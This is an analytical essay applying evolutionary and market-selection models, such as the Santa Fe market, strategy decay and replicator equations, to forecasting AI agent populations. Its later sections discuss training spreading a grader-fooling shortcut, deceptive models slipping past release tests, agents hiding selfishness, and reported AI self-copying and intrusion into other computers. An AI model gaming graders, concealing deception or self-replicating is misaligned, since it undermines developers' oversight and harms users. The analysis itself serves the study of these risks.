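Most simulated markets, including the one built by Zou and colleagues, have a fixed list of strategies. In the Santa Fe artificial stock market, described in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996), traders can invent new rules. There are 25 traders with 100 forecasting rules each. For example, a rule might apply only when the price is above its 100-period average, and forecast that the next price plus dividend will be 96% of the current total.

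Traders act on the most accurate of their rules that fit current conditions. From time to time a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, replaces each trader's worst rules with new ones made by altering or combining better ones.

When the algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, prices settled near the level that fully rational investors would pay, and rules based on price trends faded. When it ran every 250 periods, trend-based rules spread, small bubbles and crashes appeared, and trading volume was about three times as high. Arthur and colleagues suggest that faster exploration let unusual rules survive long enough to reinforce one another. In an informal test, they also saved some successful traders' rules and put those traders back into the market much later. The returning traders did worse than average because the market had changed.

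*The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* (Ehrentreich, 2002) attributes part of the result to a programming fault. When the algorithm altered a rule, it could randomly switch each of the rule's conditions on or off. Most conditions were off to begin with, so these changes switched on more than they switched off. Running the algorithm more often therefore filled the rules with price-trend conditions, whether or not they were useful.

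After Ehrentreich corrected the fault, the traders eventually ignored all the conditions, at every learning speed. Running the algorithm every 250 periods instead of every 1,000 raised trading volume by only 11%, whereas it had doubled volume in the uncorrected version used for comparison. Extreme price changes became common only when the algorithm ran every period. Fast learners earned more than slow ones, but only until the market settled. Learning speed still separates a calm market from a turbulent one in this model, but one correction moved the threshold so far that it is weak evidence of where a real market would become turbulent.

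### What happens to a pattern after publication

Real traders can read about new strategies in finance journals, so researchers can measure the decline in a strategy's returns from its publication date. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that 80 studies had used to predict which shares would do best. For most of these characteristics, they formed a portfolio that buys the most promising fifth of shares and bets against the least promising fifth.

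| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| The study's original sample | 0.58% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

In McLean and Pontiff's regression, which allows for differences between the predictors, the decline is 26% between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining. Researchers who try many characteristics will find some that worked by luck, and those should stop working as soon as the sample ends. Some traders may have known about a pattern before publication, so luck may explain less than 26%. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the published studies.

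Several other findings point to crowding. After publication, investors traded the shares in these portfolios more and bet more heavily against those with poor predicted returns. Returns fell less where the shares were hard to trade. The portfolios also began to move more closely with those based on other published predictors, as if the same investors were buying them all. McLean and Pontiff also found larger declines for predictors with higher original returns, but this is weaker evidence, since returns that were high by luck would also fall.

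Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, challenge the emphasis on publication. They generated about 29,000 accounting ratios without using any theory and selected those that looked statistically significant in the same periods as 200 published predictors. After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the mined ratios kept 51%, and the two groups declined at a similar pace.

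So a predictor can lose half its return without anyone publishing it. But many of the mined ratios measured the same things as the published predictors, such as how fast a company was investing, so traders who had read the research could have reduced the returns on both.

Luck can't be the whole explanation either. Chen and colleagues looked at the kinds of ratio that worked best from 1963 to 1980. On average, their returns didn't decline from 1981 to 2004, whereas they would have dropped immediately if the ratios had worked only by luck. After 2004, returns were about 40% of their original level. This suggests that the market had changed, and the main possible causes are traders learning from research and the arrival of the internet. Their effects are hard to separate because the internet also made it easier for traders to find and copy a strategy.

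The decline was slow, whatever its cause. Predictors still earned, on average, nearly half their original return over the post-publication period, which averaged 13 years.

### The time needed to identify a better strategy

The slowness has a statistical cause. Over t years, a strategy's expected profit grows in proportion to t. The part due to luck typically grows only with √t, because good and bad years partly cancel. An advantage of ΔS in the Sharpe ratio therefore stands out from luck by ΔS × √t standard deviations. Setting this equal to s, the confidence required, gives the formula behind the 400-year example from Scholl and colleagues:

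t = (s/ΔS)²

| Advantage in Sharpe ratio | Years needed at two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 400 |

When a strategy is compared with random trading, its advantage is its own Sharpe ratio. Farmer says that traders consider a ratio of 1 good and 2 excellent. Confirming a ratio of 1 takes four years, which he says helps explain why investors usually ask for a five-year record. Halving the advantage quadruples the time needed to confirm it, which helps explain why Scholl and colleagues expect a market's progress toward efficiency to slow as it gets closer.

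The formula assumes that the benchmark's true Sharpe ratio is known. If both strategies' ratios must be estimated from the same years of returns, and the strategies carry equal risk, the time needed is multiplied by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their returns. For two uncorrelated strategies, 400 years becomes 800. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 80, because most of the random variation affects both strategies equally and cancels when they are compared.

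Searching through many strategies makes the problem worse. A worthless strategy has about a 2.3% chance of looking good by two standard deviations. The chance that at least one does is 37% among 20 independent worthless strategies and 90% among 100. Farmer calls this the "millionth monkey" problem.

Even after investors identify a good strategy, the capital invested in it takes time to grow. Farmer estimates that a fund earning 25% a year and reinvesting everything grows tenfold in about ten years, so it would need about 30 years to go from $1 million to $1 billion. If outside investors helped it double every year, it would need about ten years. The time required for both testing and growth suggests that markets take years to decades to remove a pattern.

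### Why more copies don't always speed up a test

A market has only one history, but a developer can run many copies of an AI agent at once. If a hundred copies produced independent results, they would provide a hundred years of evidence in one year, and the 400-year test would take four years.

Results are rarely that independent. A hundred copies that trade in the same market all face the same news, and a hundred that sell to the public all face the same recession. Suppose the correlation between any two copies' results is only 0.05. The hundred trials are then worth

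100 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 17

independent ones, and the test takes about 24 years. As with Kohli's AI-advised investors, the effective number soon levels off. A million copies would be worth only 20 independent trials and would still need 20 years, so a developer would do better to find tasks whose results don't depend on the same events.

### Trading strategies written by language models

Language models can invent strategies much faster than people, which makes the shortage of evidence more noticeable. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 100 strategies for trading shares in large American companies. The model could use only approved components that didn't rely on future prices, and the system recorded every trial, including two reference strategies.

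The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. To allow for the search, Gencay calculated that the best of 102 worthless strategies would be expected to score 1.21, given how widely the scores varied. The strategy beat that, but not by enough to reach 95% confidence. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it made 4.7% in total, compared with 40.8% from holding the shares. The Sharpe ratio of the best strategy from Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

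Five smaller runs with GPT-4.1 all made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. They also failed the test, and the formula shows why they might fail even if they were good. Over four years, a Sharpe ratio of 0.65 is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero. (Human traders did no better on this score. Gencay's own rules for trading gold made 34% in their first decade and lost 13% over the next nine years, while gold itself gained 257%.)

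All five runs settled on the same family of strategies, those that buy or sell when prices break out of their usual range. In the larger search, GPT-4.1's 99 valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of ingredients. If many investors ask the same model for a strategy, they may crowd into the same one before anyone knows whether it works.

The fall from 1.69 to 0.18 is a poor measure of how quickly the profits of such strategies decay, because it happened in a simulation where no one else was copying the winner. Choosing the luckiest of 102 trials would produce a similar fall even if the market never changed.

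A language model's memory can produce a similar illusion. A model trained on text from 2023 may know which shares did well that year, so it looks skilful when tested on 2023 prices and less skilful on later ones. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) measures how far a model's advantage over buying and holding drops from one period to the next, and treats a drop as a possible sign of such hindsight. A researcher looking for crowding could easily attribute the same drop to competition.

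*Trading with the Devil* (2025) comes closer to measuring real decay. It tested strategies built on large pretrained forecasting models and found that their Sharpe ratios declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. It attributes this to the market absorbing the models' signals. But the decline began before the first release of TimesFM, one of these models, and there was no sudden drop when either version came out. Other traders may have been finding the same patterns by other means, or market conditions may have become less favourable.

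Some systems try to counter decay by replacing their own strategies. *AlphaCrafter* (Yuan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write "factors", formulas that score shares by their expected returns. The system retests each factor every 90 days and deletes those that no longer meet its standards. It also gives more weight to factors that have predicted well over the past ten trading days.

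Ten days of results is very little evidence. If daily results were independent, a factor that barely meets the system's standard for consistency would have a ten-day score with the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. The system bets against a factor when its recent score is negative enough, so it would sometimes bet against a good one because of bad luck.

Yuan and colleagues report better risk-adjusted returns for their method than for rival methods. But their live test on American shares lasted 73 trading days, so only a Sharpe ratio of about 3.7 or more would be at least two standard deviations above zero. Their backtest covers more than two years, which is better but still short.

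Models that place trades directly are even harder to assess. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) found that their results varied widely from run to run, and that they often sold immediately after buying. It therefore has the models write their strategies as code, which applies the same rules every day. This removes one source of noise, but random market movements still affect the results. *Agentic Trading* recommends recording how many ideas a system tried and withholding a final set of test data from it.

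None of this gives a reliable rate of decay for AI-written strategies. Language models have made new strategies easy to produce, and each extra candidate tested raises the standard of proof that the best one has to meet. Gencay estimates that this standard would be about 1.5 times as high for a search through 10,000 candidates as for a search through 100.

### Which tasks allow fast succession

Gencay points out that high-frequency trading can change quickly because a firm that makes thousands of trades a day collects enough evidence to judge a strategy within months. Many AI agents do work that gives even faster feedback. Suppose one agent repairs 60% of software bugs and a new version repairs 62%. If automatic tests can judge each repair, and the bugs are unrelated, about 4,800 attempts by each agent would show the difference at two standard deviations. If each attempt takes an hour and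 1,000 copies of each agent run at once, the comparison takes about five hours.

Rates of rare failures take much longer to compare. If one agent deletes a customer's data once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 20,000, the same calculation shows that comparing them takes about 240,000 tasks from each. Long-term investment advice is even harder to compare, because the results take years to arrive and all the clients are exposed to the same market. Choosing which research projects to fund has a similar problem.

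Some results of a single job can also be judged sooner than others. Tests can show within minutes that a bug is gone, but it may take a year to learn whether the repair made the program harder to maintain. If developers choose agents by their test results, the agents will quickly get better at passing tests, while the maintainability of their code could improve or deteriorate without anyone noticing.

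Agents will still replace one another in tasks where results take a long time to appear. Customers may switch because a rival is cheaper or had a good year, and a developer may withdraw a model before anyone knows how good its advice was. Rapid turnover in these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the newer agents are better.

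## What changes when agents are designed rather than evolved

People design trading strategies as well as AI agents, so being designed is not by itself a reason against treating AI agents as species. At Farmer's old firm, Prediction Company, computers made all the trading decisions, using programs developed by trial and error. However much thought went into those programs, they would still have lost their capital if they had lost money.

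Natural selection can act on variants from any source. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three, so selection may shape them whatever their designers intend. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet the conditions but reply that these are only a minimum, since dog breeding also meets them and has produced many meek and obedient animals. Predicting how selection will shape AI agents also requires knowing how new variants arise, what they inherit and who selects them.

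### An older dispute about firms

Economists had a similar argument in the early 1950s. Textbooks assumed that firms choose whatever maximises their profit. Alchian (1950) pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that under uncertainty every choice has a range of possible profits. One choice may have a higher average than another but a greater risk of heavy losses, so "maximise profit" doesn't tell a manager which to take. He proposed explaining firms' behaviour by selection instead. Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasoning, and those that make losses disappear. In this account, imitation corresponds to heredity and innovation to mutation.

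Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, some travellers stranded on that road can start again, and the traffic seems to have followed the petrol. The economist predicts what the survivors will have in common, not that any particular traveller will change course.

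Alchian also warns against treating survival as proof of skill. In an example he takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, an AI product's survival is weak evidence of good design unless we know how many rival products started.

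Edith Penrose attacked this kind of reasoning in a 1952 article, *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she argued that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common. Firms and organisms don't, in her view, because people in business pursue profit on purpose. She also complained that biological language gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'", which distracted readers from human decisions and public policy. As an example she quoted the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". (Much later, she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had changed her mind about evolutionary thinking.)

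Which of them is right about AI agents depends largely on how many people are making the choices. If 20 roads lead out of Chicago, only one has petrol, and 1,000 travellers choose at random, about 50 will take the road with petrol, and Alchian's economist will almost certainly be right. With only five travellers, there is a 77% chance that none of them takes it. If those five have a map, anyone predicting their routes should find out what it shows.

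An agent population involves both kinds of choice. Many people write instructions for agents, connect them to tools and deploy them, often by copying whatever seems to work for others. Alchian's method suits this group, because a forecaster who knows which jobs pay can predict what kinds of agent will persist without knowing why anybody built them. But only a few companies train the strongest underlying models, and Penrose's objection applies to them. To predict which models will exist next year, a forecaster has to consider what those companies plan to do and what governments will allow.

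### New agents that anticipate their rivals

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes a simulation of agents that nobody designed in detail. Over 60,000 agents at a time shared a landscape, each controlled by a small neural network. An agent that gathered enough resources could produce a child, which got a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. The agents had no goal and received no score. Over runs of up to two million steps, some populations came to make long trips for food, and others to kill their neighbours and eat what they had been carrying. The researchers had supplied an attack action, but the habit of using it spread by mutation and selection alone.

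A designer doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. Boudry and Friederich point out that engineers have some idea of what a change will do and can make large changes in one step. Farmer likewise expected people in finance to innovate much faster than random variation would, because they solve problems deliberately.

Foresight also affects where growth stops. Farmer says his population equations no longer apply to a trader who understands market impact and limits their capital. In the earlier worked example, such a trader would have stopped at half the size of one that kept reinvesting. So a forecaster who has measured every interaction correctly but misjudges whether a type's owner will limit its capital can still be wrong about its eventual size by a factor of two.

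Anticipating other developers is harder than anticipating one's own impact. Suppose a job is worth $12 million a year, split equally among the developers whose agents do it, and competing for it costs each developer $5 million a year. Two developers would make $1 million each. If four notice the job in the same month and can't see one another's plans, all four may enter, and each will lose $2 million. Developers who act on forecasts can therefore overfill a niche before any of them has earned money there, which a species that grows only by feeding can't do.

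Designed agents can also skip the early stage of an invasion. Farmer's test for whether a new strategy can invade assumes that the strategy starts too small to affect the others. But a developer with a popular product can give a new agent to all its customers on day one. The agent then changes conditions for its rivals and itself before it has shown that it can grow from small numbers. A forecaster will often learn more from developers' release plans than from growth curves.

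### Features that cross from one developer to another

Animals inherit most of their traits from their parents, but developers can copy from anyone whose work they can see. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users as Google's Chrome improved, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Someone who tracked only companies would have seen Microsoft stay in the business with a new product, but missed the spread of Chrome's technology to a rival.

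Boudry and Friederich think that when developers share improvements freely, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Sharing does seem to tangle lines of descent, but it is doubtful that it weakens selection on the traits themselves. Bacteria of different species exchange genes for antibiotic resistance, which helps resistance spread faster. Among AI agents, too, a good feature may spread after the product that introduced it has failed. It makes sense to forecast the spread of features separately from the success of the companies that invent them.

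Agents from different companies can also share a large component from the start. A tutoring agent and a purchasing agent may have different instructions, tools and customers but run on the same language model. When the developer replaces that model, both agents change. Evolved species such as hares and foxes have no shared part that someone can replace in both at once. Counting the products on sale would therefore greatly overstate the number of separate sources of change.

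### Updates that change every copy at once

How important are such changes compared with selection? Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes. In full, it has two terms:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait and w is the factor by which each type's numbers grow, with w̄ as its average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and the trait, which is positive if types with more of the trait grow faster. Δz is the change in the trait from one version of a type to the next, and E is the average over the population. The first term measures selection between types, and the second measures changes within them, including those that developers make.

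Suppose half of all shopping agents haggle aggressively and the other half politely. The number of aggressive agents grows by 20%, while the number of polite agents stays the same. Selection alone would raise the aggressive share from 50% to 54.5%. But if an update also turns a quarter of the aggressive agents polite, their share falls to 40.9%. Selection raised the share by 4.5 percentage points, and the update lowered it by 13.6.

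Hendrycks uses the equation to argue that evolution requires only some resemblance between versions, not reproduction. The equation supports this, but it also allows design to outweigh selection, as happens here even though the update reached only a quarter of the aggressive agents. In nature, the second term is usually small because most offspring closely resemble their parents and mutations vary in direction. A developer, however, can change every copy of a model in the same way on the same day.

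A simultaneous update also removes a safeguard. A harmful mutation starts in one animal, and the others carry on without it. If a developer updates all its agents together, no old ones remain that could reveal a fault by comparison or take over the work. Developers can avoid this by updating a few agents first, and a forecaster should check whether they do.

Even a perfect interaction matrix would soon become inaccurate. If a population relies on five models, and each has a 40% chance of a significant update in any month, the chance of a month with no update is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Many updates won't affect the behaviour that matters, but the only way to know which ones do is to measure again. Forecasting what will happen until the next update, and then how much that update might change, is more useful than a single smooth projection, which would leave out these possible shifts.

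### Selection before an agent reaches the market

Which trading strategies survive depends mostly on profit and investors' money. An AI agent must first satisfy its developer, who can stop it before any customer sees it. Buyers and regulators then apply their own criteria.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, where breeders control reproduction. People decided to build GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by making altered copies of itself. Breeders who wanted gentle dogs stopped aggressive ones from reproducing, so competition between dogs made them gentler. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. An AI system is "domesticated" in their sense if people control its reproduction, so a domesticated system may still be dangerous.

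Boudry and Friederich expect developers to use this control to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that a system which didn't do what people want would be "severely unfit and soon die out". A trading strategy with a serious fault usually shrinks as it loses money, but a model that fails its developer's tests may never reach a customer, which no estimate of customer demand could predict.

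Selection before release also hides information from outsiders. If one in five newly trained models deceives its users, and the developer's tests catch 90% of those, then about 2.4% of released models are deceptive. If commercial pressure weakens the tests until they catch only half, the figure rises to 11%, even though training hasn't changed. Someone who studied only released models would underestimate how often training goes wrong and would have little warning of the rise.

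Buyers and regulators sometimes select for safety as well. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and governments enforced standards. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, but Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor and that its engineers understand it less well. Passengers hear about plane crashes, whereas a customer may never discover that an agent gave bad advice. Buyers will therefore probably select more strongly for low prices and visible results than for safety they can't observe.

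### Training as a form of selection

Developers control which models they release, but they don't write a model's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another model.

Training can spread a behaviour that nobody designed or wanted. Suppose an honest method passes the grader 60% of the time, and a shortcut that fools the grader passes 70% of the time. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds of using the shortcut by 0.7/0.6. If the model starts out using the shortcut in 1% of attempts, it will use it in half of them after about 30 rounds. Biologists use the same calculation for a fitter variant spreading through a population. If the designers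 had built a better grader that passed the shortcut only 50% of the time, the shortcut would die out.

Trained models therefore lie between designed and evolved agents. People choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, and an automatic process finds behaviour that scores well. This process is more directed than evolution because it calculates which changes to the model's parameters would raise the score, instead of trying random changes. It also usually works on one model at a time, with no population of rivals. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* approvingly quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on models' parameters, designs and training procedures, and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

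Farmer's trading programs were in a similar position, and so were crops before modern genetics. Boudry and Friederich describe how plant breeders chose the traits they liked without understanding how plants inherited them. This sometimes reactivated a dormant gene that made a crop poisonous, as often happened with potatoes.

AI training has produced surprises too. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge early signs of deception and manipulation by AI systems, which the programmers had not explicitly intended. In a more ordinary example, every model tested in Microsoft's simulated marketplace tended to accept the first offer, a habit that probably no developer set out to create.

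A developer's intentions therefore don't fully predict what training will produce. In the shortcut example, a forecaster could predict better by looking at what the grader rewards, or by testing the model at several stages of training. The model would use the shortcut in about 4.5% of attempts after ten rounds and 18% after twenty, so the trend would be visible well before the shortcut became the usual method.

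### Whether selection will favour selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that selection will tend to make the most influential AI agents selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Companies under competitive pressure will give agents more freedom. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent that never breaks the law, plus some others, so it will generally do better. Even if some developers build considerate agents, others can build less considerate ones and take their customers. *AI and Evolution* makes the related argument that people copy the agents that look most successful, including those whose harmful methods nobody has noticed.

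Much of this depends on detection. An agent with extra options benefits only if using them does it more good than harm. If each violation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming to light, a single agent could break a rule many times without much risk. But the copies of a model share one reputation, and if together they break the rule 50,000 times, the chance that at least one violation comes to light is over 99%. Customers or the developer might then abandon the whole model. That risk gives little protection where nobody can trace the harm or the agent's buyers don't mind it, so Hendrycks's argument is strongest there.

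Boudry and Friederich reply that developers will notice selfish behaviour and select against it. An agent might hide its selfishness to survive this selection, but they argue that appealing to this possibility is circular, because the agent would already have to be selfish. Natural selection could explain such an agent only if selfishness built up over many generations without an effective response from developers, and Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect that.

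Their reply relies on developers noticing, but the shortcut example suggests how they might not. As the shortcut spreads, the model's score rises, so training seems to be going well. Such behaviour needn't be selfish, though, since it may not help the model spread after release.

Boudry also argues that today's models only appear to deceive, because successful deception doesn't affect how many of them there will be. But a developer's release decisions could create that link. If tests reveal that a model deceives its users, the developer might withhold it and release another model with the same fault that the tests missed, which might then serve as the basis for later versions. Release tests favour models that behave well, but also those whose bad behaviour goes undetected, even if no model wants to survive.

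*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises the same weakness. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes this but notes that dog breeders worked in the same way for thousands of years. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a dog doesn't work out what the breeder is looking for, while Boudry and Friederich accept that an advanced AI agent might learn how people select it.

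On the whole, the critics are more convincing about selfishness in general, because selection favours whatever the selectors reward, and that need not be selfish. Hendrycks is more convincing about harmful behaviour that makes money and that buyers and developers can't see. Forecasting which traits will spread requires knowing what developers measure as well as knowing that they compete.

Both sides agree that AI agents would be far more dangerous if people lost control of their reproduction. Müller and his co-authors distinguish a "breeder" scenario, where people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection happens without that control. They do so in the paper that began their exchange with Boudry, which is summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Boudry and Friederich call the loss of control "going feral". They accept that agents that copied themselves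 and competed for computing time could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears, though they think very intelligent agents might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution also requires the copies to vary and some variants to spread faster than others. But copying removes one obstacle to evolution, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

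Farmer's equations would fit feral agents better than the agents that companies sell today, because the growth of each type of feral agent would depend directly on the resources it could obtain. Developers' plans, now among the best guides to an agent population, would become much less useful. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a group of agents has become able to evolve. Forecasters would need such criteria too, to know when to switch from relying on developers' plans to using Farmer's equations.

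## Forecasting the make-up and size of an agent population

Developers' plans determine much of what enters an agent population, but forecasters can also measure how the types of agents already in it affect one another, which helps predict each type's share. Predicting the total number of agents requires a separate calculation that compares how fast the population gains and loses them.

### Measuring how types affect one another

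A forecaster first needs to know who deals with whom, which transaction logs would show. If exploitative agents make up 10% of a marketplace but approach five times as many partners as other agents do, they account for about 36% of all approaches. A head count would therefore greatly understate their influence.

It is hard to infer causes from logs, though. If exploiters multiply during a sales boom, everyone's earnings may rise at the same time, making the exploiters look helpful. A tester can avoid this problem by putting chosen numbers of each type into a closed copy of the marketplace, giving them the same tasks and recording what each type earns. The numbers stay fixed throughout, as wealth did when Scholl and colleagues measured returns in their simulated market.

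To estimate the interaction matrix, the tester adds agents of one type and leaves the others in place. If ten extra exploiters lower ordinary agents' average earnings from $5.00 to $4.60, the entry for exploiters' effect on ordinary agents is −$0.04 per exploiter. With ten types, the tester can fill the whole matrix by running one baseline mix and ten variations, repeating each run often enough to average out luck. As with the matrix for the three trading strategies, the entries may hold only near the baseline.

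A forecaster can also run Farmer's invasion test on agents by filling a marketplace with established agents, adding a few newcomers, and checking whether the newcomers earn more than established agents normally do. If two types can each invade a population of the other, the forecaster should expect them to coexist.

### Building a game from simulations

Game theory can predict how such contests end, but only from a table of what each player earns in every situation. Nobody can write down that table for a complicated market. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which the computer scientist Michael Wellman and others have developed since about 2000, fills in the table by simulation.

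Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give an example with three bidders and three auctions, held one after another. The highest bidder wins each item and pays its own bid. A bidder's strategy is to offer 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings. There are ten possible mixes of these strategies, and they simulated each one 10,000 times. Their results contain several invasion tests:

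| Established strategy | What established bidders earn among themselves | Newcomer's strategy | What a lone newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 30% | 51.5 | Bid 50% | 44.2 |
| Bid 50% | 36.8 | Bid 30% | 36.9 |
| Bid 70% | 22.0 | Bid 50% | 29.9 |

Game theorists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer can invade it. Bidding 30% is stable against both alternatives, including bidding 50%. In the second row, the newcomer's advantage is only 0.1, which could be due to chance.

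The newcomer's relative success depends on which established bidders it is compared with. In the second row, the two bidders who face the newcomer earn 40.9 each, more than the newcomer does, because its low bids leave more for them. If these three bidders were the entire population, the newcomer would earn the least and nobody would copy it. But in a large population, most established bidders never meet the newcomer, and they earn 36.8 each.

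*When Agents Lie* (2026) compares agents within the same group. In its version of the El Farol bar game, when Claude agents were the minority among GPT agents, they did better than the majority in all three arrangements tested. When GPT agents were the minority among Claude agents, they did worse than the majority in two of the three. This suggests Claude agents would spread at the expense of GPT agents. To be confident of that in a large population, a forecaster would also need to know what GPT agents earn when no Claude agent is present.

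Group size can reverse a result too. With five bidders in the auctions instead of three, bidders who all offer 30% earn 37.6 each, while a lone newcomer who offers 50% earns 39.2, so the newcomer can now invade. The strategies and the auction rules are the same in both cases.

As in the contests between trading algorithms, large groups have too many mixes to test them all. With n agents and k types, the number is

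(n + k − 1)! / [n! × (k − 1)!]

which is over four trillion for 100 agents of ten types. But checking whether one type can hold the population against the other nine takes only ten simulations, one of the type alone and one with each kind of newcomer. Wellman and colleagues also describe ways to approximate a large game with a small one, in which each player represents many. One analysis of financial markets used games of four or six players to study up to 216 traders, and the errors were small compared with the ordinary variation in results.

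The table includes only strategies that somebody thought to test. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wright, 2016) suggests training a program to trade against the predicted mix in a simulated double auction. If the program finds a more profitable strategy, the predicted mix can't be a resting point. If it finds none, a better strategy may still exist, because the program can't search every possibility.

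### From earnings to shares

The replicator equation is the standard way to turn a table of earnings into a forecast of shares:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is what it earns, and f̄ is the population's average earnings. A type's share grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

Take an invented population of exploiters and ordinary agents. When exploiters have a share x, each exploiter earns 4 − 6x and each ordinary agent earns 2 − x. Exploiters do worse as they become common because they compete for the same victims. A rare exploiter earns 4 while the ordinary agents around it earn 2, so exploiters can invade. A rare ordinary agent among exploiters earns 1 while they each lose 2, so ordinary agents can invade too. The mix settles where both earn the same:

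4 − 6x = 2 − x, so x = 0.4

At that point each type earns 1.6. In the replicator equation, the exploiters' share, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2 − 5x), which is positive below 40% and negative above it. Starting from 1%, their share reaches 39% after 4.7 units of time. The equation doesn't specify the length of a unit, which might be a week if operators review their agents every few days, or a year if they rarely do.

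Small errors in measurement can matter. If a rare exploiter really earns 4.5 instead of 4, the balance is at 50%.

Now suppose a developer updates all the ordinary agents to recognise the most common tricks, so that each exploiter earns only 1 − 6x. This is less than the 2 − x that an ordinary agent earns, whatever the exploiters' share x, so the exploiters die out. Starting at 40% of the population, they lose 1.4 each at first, and their share falls to 1% within 2.9 units of time. The earnings of each ordinary agent rise from 1.6 towards 2.

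The forecast of 40% was right for the old agents. More data from before the release would have made it more precise, but no more accurate for the updated agents. If a rare exploiter earns c, the population is in balance when exploiters make up (c − 2)/5 of it. Reducing c from 4 to 3 would therefore halve their share, and reducing it to 2 or less would eliminate them. Finding the new value of c requires running the updated agents in controlled mixes before the release, which the developer can do but outsiders usually can't.

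Tables for real language models go out of date in the same way. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses a table of earnings based on 80,100 simulated games between 13 models. These include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced. If the two players in a game have different roles, 13 models make 169 pairings. A fourteenth model adds 27 pairings, and the old games contain no data on them.

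### Fast and slow traders choosing a market

*Strategic Market Choice* (Wah, Hurd and Wellman, 2015) used these methods to forecast which of two markets traders would choose. One was an ordinary continuous market, and the other held frequent batch auctions, the proposed remedy for races between fast traders. The simulation had 21 fast traders and 21 slow ones. Fast traders returned to the market twice as often, so they could exploit slow traders' out-of-date offers.

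Wah and colleagues used replicator dynamics to find mixes of strategies where no trader seemed to gain by switching. They then checked each mix against strategies they had left out, and if one did better, they added it and searched again. Even a reduced version of the game would have required simulating 681,264 mixes, so they concentrated on the promising ones.

The table shows how often the batch market was a trader's best choice in one of the four settings, when the trader's own group was evenly split between the markets.

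| Traders of the other group in the batch market | Slow trader prefers the batch market | Fast trader prefers the batch market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 21 | 100% | 0% |
| 7 of 21 | 83% | 13% |
| 14 of 21 | 67% | 67% |
| 21 of 21 | 31% | 100% |

Slow traders avoid fast ones, and fast traders follow slow ones, which Wah and colleagues describe as a predator-prey relation. The chase can end because slow traders are also safer together. Once the other slow traders have gathered in one market, a slow trader usually does best to join them, even if the fast traders are there too.

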